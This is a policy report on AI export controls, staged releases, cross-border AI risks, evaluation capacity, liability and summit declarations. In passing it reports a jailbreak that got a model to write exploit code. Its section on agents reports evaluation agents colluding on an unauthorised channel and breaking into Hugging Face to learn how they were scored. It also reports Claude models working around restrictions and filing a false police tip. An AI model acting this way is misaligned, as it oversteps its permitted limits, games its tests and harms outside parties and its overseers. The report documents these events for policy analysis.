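The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it. This suggests that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders can repeat the test fairly easily.

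The suspension lasted eighteen days, and the two models came back in stages.

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9–12 June | The public worldwide | A small number of selected partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26–30 June | No customers | US organisations that the government had approved |
| From 1 July | The public worldwide | Approved US organisations; talks continued about other partners, including foreign ones |

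The letter of 26 June listed the approved organisations in an annex and kept the controls for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and compute for joint research. DW reports that Lutnick tied lifting the controls to such commitments.

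Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). This may not reassure customers in Brazil or Kenya. According to the Tunisian website Noqta (2026), he also warned in the letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its promises.

The legal basis for this was thin. The department relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also used a BIS regulation that lets it tell a company privately that an export needs a licence because the item might reach a foreign military intelligence service. Mayer Brown points out that this regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered all foreigners.

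It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export, because the user receives answers but never sees the weights or the source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS published opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress has also been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. Harvard Law Review expects the government to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and to argue that access therefore amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. However, export rules for foreigners inside the United States don't cover ordinary compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from one to its source code. This comparison is persuasive as a reading of the rules but less so as policy, because Anthropic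 has itself complained that developers such as DeepSeek copied its models' abilities through distillation.

An American company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, members of Congress asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the required procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a hearing that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). By the time of the hearing, the government had lifted the order but had not given up its claim to the power to issue such orders.

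### How other governments reacted

The European Commission responded that controls on AI "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). She also urged faster work on reducing the EU's dependence on foreign technology. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, drew a similar lesson, saying "It is never a good idea to have one option" (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). Whitford, Patel and Newman describe the order as a warning for India as well (*US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, 2026).

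G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised how dangerous frontier models could be, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He mainly argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) argued that the order also undercut the US government's own programme to export AI to its allies.

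The G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models, mainly for cyber defence. Macron expected progress within weeks (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The scheme would suit France or Japan, both longtime American allies. Kenya, a guest at the summit, has much less to offer in return, and Sierra Leone did not attend.

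Allied governments mostly wanted access for themselves rather than an end to the restriction. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should help set the controls, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In the last week of June, with the controls still in force, the EU and several European governments joined the American-led Pax Silica. They had complained loudly, and their choice of closer ties with the country that had cut them off suggests they had few alternatives. The European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) correctly said that the order had come with "No warning. No right of appeal." It also called for three times as much public money for European models, a predictable request from a group that lobbies for more than 3,000 European AI companies.

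### Releasing a model in stages

Developers also restrict access to models without being ordered to. In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few selected organisations first and to the public later, if at all. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with the first version of Mythos, which it offered to companies and agencies in the Project Glasswing programme so they could repair their systems and browsers, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

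The purpose is to give defenders a head start. Suppose a model can find a hundred serious flaws in a web browser. If the browser's maker has the model for two months before anyone else, the maker can fix many of those flaws and send the repairs to all its users, including those in Freetown, who never had access to the model. People in countries outside the programme therefore benefit whenever they use the same software as people inside it. They don't benefit when the software is local, because no Glasswing partner has much reason to check the system a Kenyan bank wrote for itself or the one Sierra Leone uses to register births.

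An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers show their most capable models to the US government before any other partner. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the threshold for which models count is classified. According to Mayer Brown, another American developer said on 26 June that it was releasing its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request, and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. Cooperation is formally voluntary, but a company that has just seen Anthropic lose its best products for two weeks will probably hesitate to refuse.

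The EU can also put pressure on developers. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same with Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said that the EU would obtain access if it needed to once its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Companies that refuse risk fines of up to 3% of their global revenue, according to Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency*. The threat works only because developers don't want to lose the EU market. If Sierra Leone passed the same law, a developer could stop selling there. And if American export law barred an American company from giving the EU access, the EU could only make the company choose which government to disobey.

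A developer might also never release a model. If American companies kept their best models to themselves, the United States would gain far more than Kenya, even though customers in Ohio and Nairobi would be equally excluded. The companies could use the models to design better products, do research and train the next models, and they would pay most of their taxes and wages at home. Other governments would also find it harder to learn what the models could do. Withholding a model could still be right if nobody knew how to release it safely, since the harm might reach Kenya too.

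### Whether open-weight models are a substitute

Open-weight models are the most obvious protection against a repeat of June 2026, because nobody can recall them. Most of the leading ones are Chinese. They are good enough for many purposes, such as helping with a tax form or a lesson plan, and Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the work that led the US government to suspend Fable 5.

How far open models lag behind frontier models depends on the task. Abecassis and colleagues put the lag at about three months for some abilities and more than six months overall. Even a short lag matters a great deal in computer security, because attackers may get a new ability before defenders do. If attackers get a frontier model in January and a hospital's defenders don't get an open-weight equivalent until July, the attackers have six months to search the hospital's systems for flaws that its defenders can't yet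 find.

Running an open-weight model can be expensive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least thirteen chips. Servers usually hold eight, which means renting two servers, or sixteen chips. At $2.50 per chip per hour, running them day and night costs about $350,000 a year, as much as 1,460 subscriptions at $20 a month. A large ministry might find this worthwhile, but a district hospital would do better with a smaller model that fits on one chip or a subscription to a hosted model, although a subscription would again make it dependent on a supplier who can close its account.

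A company that hosts its own model still depends on access to chips. A Malaysian company that wants to run a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia now needs an American licence for new chips. Renting a server abroad avoids the purchase but makes the company depend on a foreign cloud provider. The developer of an open-weight model therefore can't refuse a user, but the chip maker, the licensing office and often the cloud provider still can.

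The next version of an open model may also not be open. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies in the frontier states to press developers to stop releasing weights as the models become more dangerous. Companies may also have commercial reasons to stop. A country could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but they would fall further behind every month. Licences can also restrict how models are used. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, prohibits most military uses, so a defence ministry would be unwise to build on them.

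The security objections to Chinese open-weight models are partly right. A model that runs on a country's own servers needn't send any data to China, so the worry about spying applies much more to the developer's online service than to the downloaded model. But nobody can yet examine a model's trillion parameters and rule out hidden behaviour, such as inserting weak code when a request mentions a particular government. The model may also reflect Chinese censorship on some subjects. These concerns apply to any foreign model, and an American one that runs only on American servers is even harder to inspect. A government can reduce the risk by testing the model itself and keeping it away from its most sensitive systems.

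The availability of Chinese models also gives poorer countries some bargaining power, because American companies have more reason to offer good terms to customers who can go elsewhere. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China offered developing countries a package of training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over the rules for AI. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said there that his country was ready to develop AI with partners including China.

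For everyday work, open-weight models are an adequate substitute where someone can pay for the hardware to run them, and a sensible backup for governments that mainly use American services. They are a poor substitute in cyber defence and in industries that compete on having the best model. Governments also need to set up the backup in advance, because a ministry that starts looking for servers only when it loses access will be offline for months.

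### When a safety restriction widens inequality

Restricting access to a frontier model can protect even the people it excludes. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, whereas defenders have to find and fix every serious one, so giving everyone such a model at once would probably help attackers more at first. Hospitals in countries with few security experts would be among the easiest targets.

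Safeguards reduce this danger but don't remove it. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities at once. When officials first hear of a new jailbreak, they can't know whether it is minor. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument for suspending access quickly and broadly in that situation and settling the technical merits later. Customers may lose some weeks of work to a needless suspension, but nobody can undo an attack on a power grid. Officials may also have intelligence that they can't publish without revealing how they got it.

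Restrictions on chips and on copying models have a longer-term purpose. The ban on selling chips to China would achieve much less if China's armed forces could rent American chips in Malaysia, or if Chinese developers could distil American models. Macron objected to the June order, but he also wanted to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments.

All this justifies restricting dangerous abilities for as long as defenders need to prepare, but it doesn't justify denying access based on nationality. Under the June order as written, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5 while a nurse in Stockholm could not. The nationality restriction was also nearly impossible to enforce, because developers don't ask new customers for their nationality, software can disguise a user's location, and an American could forward the answers to someone abroad, as R Street Institute's *The Fable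 Fiasco* points out.

A safety restriction widens inequality when a country loses something it can't get elsewhere and receives no equivalent protection. How much depends on who decided whom the restriction covers and how long it lasts. By this standard, the June order did little direct damage because it was short, older models kept working and Americans lost access too. The lasting harm is that every foreign buyer now has to plan for a repeat. A Swedish assessment from Uppsala University (2026) describes Europe's best cyber defences as "granted by a private company, licensed by a foreign government, and revocable". Large companies can prepare for a withdrawal by keeping a second supplier in reserve, but a clinic in Sierra Leone usually can't.

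Staged release is easier to defend, because repairs to shared software reach everyone. It would be fairer if developers chose partners by what most needs protection. A company that makes payment software for half of Africa has a better claim to early access than another American bank. Developers could also run the model on such a company's code and send back a list of flaws, which would protect its customers without giving the company a model that could be used to attack others.

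The November chip rule addresses a real loophole but puts much of the burden on companies in Malaysia, Brazil and the other added countries, which have to wait while companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the same places. The security argument for this difference is that BIS can inspect and punish an American company more easily. But the danger comes from who rents the chips, and American operators can also be careless about their customers. BIS could instead require every data centre in these countries to verify its customers, keep records and admit inspectors, and exempt any operator that complied, wherever it has its headquarters.

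## Which AI risks reach countries that build no frontier models, and who can test for them

Export controls and staged releases limit which countries can use a frontier model, but have much less effect on which countries it can harm. Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies, said in November 2026 that "the risk can travel anywhere" even if only a couple of countries develop the models, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). A government with no frontier developer in its country can do a lot about some of these risks but almost nothing about others.

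### How the risks cross borders

A cyberattack needs only an internet connection, and AI can work on many targets at once. Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, called the threat "unprecedented" in October. It had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80% more than before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Attacks may have grown by less than 80%, because an agency also issues more warnings when it looks harder for threats.

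Officials disagree about how soon the worst attacks will come, or are talking about different targets. Allied intelligence bodies warned in June that "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years, and partly blames organisations that bought "tech on the cheap" (NCSC's *Cyber chief*, 2026). An AI-enabled breach of Canada's arms export system has already involved 125,000 files on its defence industry. Experts suspect someone was mapping the industry for a foreign power, though there is no evidence of that yet (Newsroom America's *Tech coalition urges urgent post-quantum encryption after NSA warning on AI-found weaknesses*, 2026).

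Any government can install software fixes promptly, keep backups offline and pay for an incident response team, whose specialists contain attacks and restore systems. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 such teams and low-income countries have six. There are about 25 low-income countries, so at least three-quarters of them have no team.

An AI agent, a model that takes actions such as running commands or filling in web forms, can also cause harm without anyone intending an attack. An agent in a Virginia data centre can reach a public website in Freetown as easily as a website in Ohio. The website's owner can record visitors' activity and limit what they may do without logging in, but often can't tell an agent from a person.

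The biological worry is that a model could help someone with limited training make or spread a dangerous pathogen, which travellers would then carry abroad. A health ministry in Nairobi can't see what people elsewhere ask a model, but it can fund laboratories and clinics that spot outbreaks early, which is worth doing for natural diseases anyway. It also has a legal right to some warning, because the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. No treaty creates a comparable duty for AI incidents.

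Fraud is easier to fight at home, because the money usually passes through a local bank or phone company, which can delay large payments and call the customer. Arup, a British engineering firm, confirmed in 2024 that criminals had deceived it with fake voices and images. An employee in Hong Kong had sent them about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be colleagues. Small languages have given some protection, since few foreign criminals could write a convincing message in Krio, Sierra Leone's most widely spoken language. That protection will weaken as models improve in more languages, although poorer countries need that improvement.

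Political persuasion is harder to police. If an AI conversation cost ten cents, a foreign group could hold one with each of Sierra Leone's roughly 3.4 million registered voters for $340,000, assuming they were all online. Sierra Leone's government can require political advertisers to identify themselves, but it has little influence over foreign platforms. It might also misuse a law against foreign persuasion to silence its opponents.

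Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it. Sierra Leone's government has no power to shut down a model in someone else's data centre. It can keep manual controls for its water and electricity and be careful about what it connects to AI. These precautions would help in a limited incident but probably not in a very large one. A country that builds no frontier models depends almost entirely on the developer and the developer's government for protection from this risk.

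### Agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI admitted in late August that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

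Anthropic reported similar incidents on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

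In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The best-documented victims are American. This may be because developers test their agents mostly on American and English-language sites, but American institutions are also more likely to hear about an incident and get journalists to cover it. Philadelphia's police are in the developer's own country and still waited two months. If an agent had filed a false claim with Sierra Leone's land registry, the registry would probably have found out only if the developer noticed, worked out who ran the site, and decided to tell someone there.

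A registry can improve its chances at little cost by keeping its website records for a year. Many organisations delete theirs after 30 days, which would have been too soon to check what happened in a case like Philadelphia's. It also costs little to publish an address for incident reports that somebody reads, though this only helps if the developer uses it.

### The cryptography warning

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages private and proves who sent them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't name the algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries.

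| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the weaknesses | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2 December | US government | From the companies |
| By 3 December | United Kingdom | From its American partner, through classified channels |
| 2 December | Everyone else, without technical details | From a public warning by three US agencies |
| 3 December | The public, with some confirmation | From a British briefing to journalists |
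| 5 December | The public, with the discoverers' names | From the companies' joint statement |

Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reported that the American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". At the same time, one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the call in a joint statement, which BNN Bloomberg's *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) described as rare. The head of Cloudflare, one of the eight, wrote that "we were briefed on something", according to Information Age's *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). Cloudflare therefore seems to have known more than most governments.

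Even Britain heard about the discovery indirectly. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that it was "new" and "valid" but referred questions about who had made it to the NSA (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). Australia also called for faster migration (Kovacs, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) did the same on 3 December, after the NSA's statement (Teraz.sk, *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI*, 2026). It is unclear whether Australia or Germany had private notice.

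Every government could still act on the public warning. The new American standards are public, and the companies say the weaknesses don't affect those standards. A ministry that can't switch completely can use hybrid encryption, which BSI's *Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) recommends. It combines an old method with a post-quantum one, so breaking only one of them doesn't immediately expose the data. For systems that can't take the new standards yet, the NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) advises organisations to keep pace with cryptography that is changing faster than usual. In practice, this means buying systems whose algorithms they can replace without replacing everything else.

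Many people will get post-quantum encryption without having to do anything. Whitehouse said that it already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and that reputable services and automatic updates will extend it to more users. Like other fixes to shared software, this helps Kenyans as well as Britons.

The people who run locally built systems have a harder job. Suppose Kenya's government has forty systems to convert and enough engineers to convert ten a year. If only eight used the weakened algorithms, the government could protect them all in the first year if it knew which ones they were. Otherwise, it might leave one of them until the fourth year. The NSA's guidance lists methods for operators to remove, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies use widely. But it doesn't say whether anyone has broken them, and it is mainly for US national security systems.

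Switching to a new encryption system quickly matters most for information that must stay secret for a long time. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and a new system doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied. Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he said would remain "the domain of national security". That is more reassuring for bank customers than for a foreign ministry in Nairobi, whose most likely eavesdroppers are other governments. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so it has an interest in weaknesses that others don't know about, though there is no public evidence that it has used this one.

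Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish converting their systems in the first half of 2027, ahead of the official timetables. Britain has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, even though its officials know about the discovery. The difference doesn't prove that the companies are more worried, because software companies can change their systems faster than a government can. Still, a cautious government elsewhere would plan for the earlier date where possible.

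Keeping the details secret was reasonable because publishing the methods would have helped attackers before defenders could respond. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two earlier attacks in July, but neither affected systems in use. Telling every government in confidence wouldn't have been much safer than publishing. If each government had a 1% chance of leaking the details, telling five would give about a 5% chance of a leak, and telling 190 would give about 85%.

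The American agencies could have helped other countries more without revealing the mathematics. They could have given all governments the same practical advice on the same day, including which kinds of system to convert first, and sent engineers to help the governments with the fewest staff. Saying which systems to convert first might give attackers a hint, but the NSA's list of methods to remove already does that.

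### What independent evaluation requires

A country that relies on another government's warnings has to trust that government's judgement about what to disclose. Testing models itself would give it some independence. But a model's refusal to write attack code doesn't show whether it is able to. To find out, an evaluator needs a version with fewer safeguards and enough time to try different approaches. If the model is closed, only the developer can provide that version. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A government outside that group has to rely on the company's account of how dangerous those abilities are.

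The next obstacle is staffing. Testing for cyber risk takes people who can find and exploit flaws, and testing for biological risk takes biologists with security clearance. Developers and banks want to hire the same people and can usually pay more. Britain's government gave an initial £100 million to the task force that became its AI Security Institute, far more than most countries could spend on a similar body.

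For many evaluations, salaries will cost more than compute. If each attempt costs $5, testing a hosted model on 200 tasks with ten attempts at each costs $10,000. Renting enough chips to run a very large open-weight model costs about $6,700 a week. Tests of agents that work for days can cost much more.

Very few countries have all of this. The United States and Britain have public institutes with technical staff and working relationships with the leading developers. The EU has fewer such relationships but can use its law to demand access. Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and France have public testing bodies, though none has the same influence over American companies. China can test its own models. Gill said that many countries can neither test foreign models nor prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches.

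Most of these countries don't need to build a complete institute. A flaw in a model's biological safeguards is the same in every country, so Sierra Leone could use Britain's test results if Britain shared them and someone in Sierra Leone could interpret them. Local evaluators are most useful for tests that nobody else is likely to run, such as whether a model gives safe medical advice in Krio or how an agent behaves on the national tax website. These tests mainly require clinicians, translators and a few engineers.

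### The international network and testing in local languages

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the main attempt to share the work of testing. Its ten founding members are Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it in December 2025, dropping the word "safety". Kenya is the only African founding member, and there are none from Latin America. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Paris Declaration mentions the network as a way to make test methods and results "more comparable and accessible" across regions.

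The members ran their first joint test in November 2024 and a larger, multilingual one in early 2025. Singapore's institute led the second test, which the participants describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). They tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and resistance to jailbreaks. People and an AI model judged the answers. The published list of participants includes every founding member except the United States.

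The safeguards varied in strength between languages and types of harm. In general, safeguards have worked less well in some languages than in English, particularly those with less training text. The AI judge's reliability also varied, so a country that uses a model to grade the answers may get wrong results in the languages where it most needs accurate ones.

There were enough prompts to show a problem but too few to rank the languages precisely. If the members divided the 6,000 prompts evenly, each language had about 600, or 120 in each category. A difference of five percentage points in one category would then be only six answers, which could easily be chance. The models tested were also older than today's frontier models and came from developers other than Anthropic and OpenAI, so a government can't tell from these results whether Claude or GPT has the same weaknesses.

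A third exercise in 2025 tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to test agents properly, since small choices about the setup can change the result. This was sensible at the time, but it means that a Kenyan bank can't use the results to decide which agent to buy.

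Kenya's membership shows how a country without a developer can contribute. Kiswahili has many millions of speakers in East Africa, so Tanzania and Uganda can use the results too. Krio, Hausa and Amharic weren't among the ten languages, but adding one would take little work. If two reviewers each spent three minutes on each of 600 answers, they would need 60 hours in total. Translation would take longer, because a literal translation of an American prompt may make no sense in Freetown. A university department could still do the work in a few weeks, as long as the developer was willing to fix the problems it found.

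### Who pays when harm crosses a border

Suppose an American company's AI agent deletes the records of a hospital in Freetown, and the hospital spends $2 million to restore them. If the hospital sues in Sierra Leone and wins, it still has to persuade an American court to enforce the judgment. If it sues in California, the company may argue that the case belongs in Sierra Leone. The hospital must also show that the company was careless and that this caused the loss, but most of the evidence is in the company's records. If the hospital was a paying customer, it may have accepted terms that limit what it can claim.

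The hospital's case is weaker still if a criminal used the model to attack it. The developer would blame the criminal, whom nobody may ever find. With an open-weight model, the hospital might be unable to show which model the criminal used.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A win could indirectly help foreign victims by establishing what a careful developer has to do. But California's government is acting for people in California, and Sierra Leone has no official with similar power over an American company.

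Europeans will soon have a better remedy, because the EU's revised product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can often claim from an importer or representative inside it. The rules compensate individuals rather than businesses, so a European hospital couldn't use them to recover its own $2 million. Sierra Leone could pass a similar law, but many AI companies have no office there and no local assets for a court to seize.

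Governments can also make claims against each other. In the Trail Smelter case, Canada paid the United States after fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia damaged farmland in Washington State, and the arbitrators held that a country must not let its territory be used to cause serious harm in another. Sierra Leone could make the same argument about harm from an AI system run in a US data centre. But Canada had agreed to arbitration, and the United States would have to do the same. Lawyers would also dispute whether a rule about fumes applies to software, and how closely a government must supervise private companies to protect people abroad.

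Space law has a clearer rule. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless and even if a private company built it. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. A similar treaty for AI would spare the Freetown hospital a lawsuit in California, since Sierra Leone's government could make the claim. It would be harder to apply, because a cyberattack is often harder to trace than a fallen satellite. Frontier states could also owe enormous sums.

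The Paris Declaration's signatories recognised that laws should clarify responsibility for large-scale damage "including where harm crosses borders", but they created no right to compensation. The United States could go further without a treaty by requiring its developers to carry insurance that pays foreign victims on the same terms as American ones. This would raise the price of AI a little for everyone, including Kenyans and Sierra Leoneans, but at present the victims bear most of the cost of the damage.

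## What the safety declarations promise to countries that do not build frontier models

Governments have left many things out of their declarations on advanced AI, including a right to compensation. Groups of governments signed six main declarations between November 2023 and November 2026. Four came out of a series of summits at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. The New Delhi summit was the first of the series in the Global South, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). The other two are the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models of 21 September 2026 and the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026.

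The table compares the six on five points. "Capacity building" means giving a country the skills, data, infrastructure and institutions to use, test and regulate AI on its own.

| Declaration | Who led it and who signed | What developers must do | What non-frontier countries receive | Who pays | What happens on breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | UK; 28 governments and the EU, including the US and China | Nothing specific | Support in principle for capacity building | No one named | Nothing |
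| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and UK; 10 governments and the EU on the main text, 27 and the EU on a broader one | Nothing in the governments' texts; 16 companies made separate voluntary promises | Support for training; encouragement to take part in governance | No one named | Nothing |
| Paris, February 2025 | France and India; 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK | Nothing new | A new initiative for "public interest AI" | The initiative's founders, with no sum in the text | Nothing |
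| New Delhi, February 2026 | India; 89 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Follow voluntary principles | A shared aim of "democratising AI resources" | No one has to | Nothing |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Norway and Finland head the list; 20 countries and the European Commission | Submit to mandatory testing, if others act on the request | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation, if others act on the request | No one named | Nothing |
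| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | France; nine governments and nine companies | Disclose risks, support some outside testing, be able to shut models down | A public repository of test findings | No one named | Nothing |

The United States and China both signed only at Bletchley and in New Delhi, where governments asked little of developers.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and that they should address the danger together. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed alongside the United States and China, which build frontier models. The signatories welcomed policies that might help developing countries build AI capacity, but none committed to providing that help.

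In Seoul six months later, a small group of rich countries agreed on more among themselves than with the other countries. Ten governments and the EU signed the main declaration and a plan for their public research institutes to cooperate on AI safety, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The three African governments signed only a broader ministerial statement the next day, with 24 others and the EU. The promises to developing countries appear in that statement, and cover digital literacy, training and ways of governing AI that encourage these countries to take part.

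Sixteen companies, including Google and Meta, made their own promises in Seoul. The strongest was a promise not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't sufficiently reduce its risks, though each company decides for itself what level of risk is too high. The governments that signed the ministerial statement said they would agree on shared thresholds for severe risk, but the statement from the next summit, in Paris nine months later, contains none.

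CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes the Paris meeting of February 2025 as a shift from safety to "action", which in practice meant getting more people to use AI. This suited poorer countries better. The signatories, who included seven African states, put accessibility first among their priorities (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They also announced a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support projects in areas including data, compute, training and finance, "for all and by all".

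The incubator began work as Current AI, with about $400 million in pledges from governments, charities and companies. If it spent all of that on rented chips, it could run a very large open-weight model in roughly 1,100 places for one year. The money would be useful for a few dozen well-chosen projects but is far too little to give every poor country a reliable supply of computing power.

DW reported that China signed the statement and the US and UK declined. The UK objected that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't address national security, while US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back (ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*). The British objection was fair, but Vance's fits the statement less well because it contains hardly any regulation.

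The New Delhi declaration attracted far more signatures. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries two days after the summit's main gathering. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) put the total a few days later at 89 countries and the EU, including every G7 member. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that China also signed. The declaration refers to "enabling all countries to develop, adopt and deploy AI" and groups its aims under seven "chakras", or pillars, one of which is democratising AI resources. But CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* notes that the principles are voluntary, a point the French safety research centre CeSIA also made in the title of its newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras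 and zero constraint for AI").

Governments had some chance to comment before the New Delhi summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that the Council circulated to member governments on 10 February, nine days before the summit. A ministry that already employs AI lawyers can propose changes in that time, but one that first has to find lawyers would hardly be able to.

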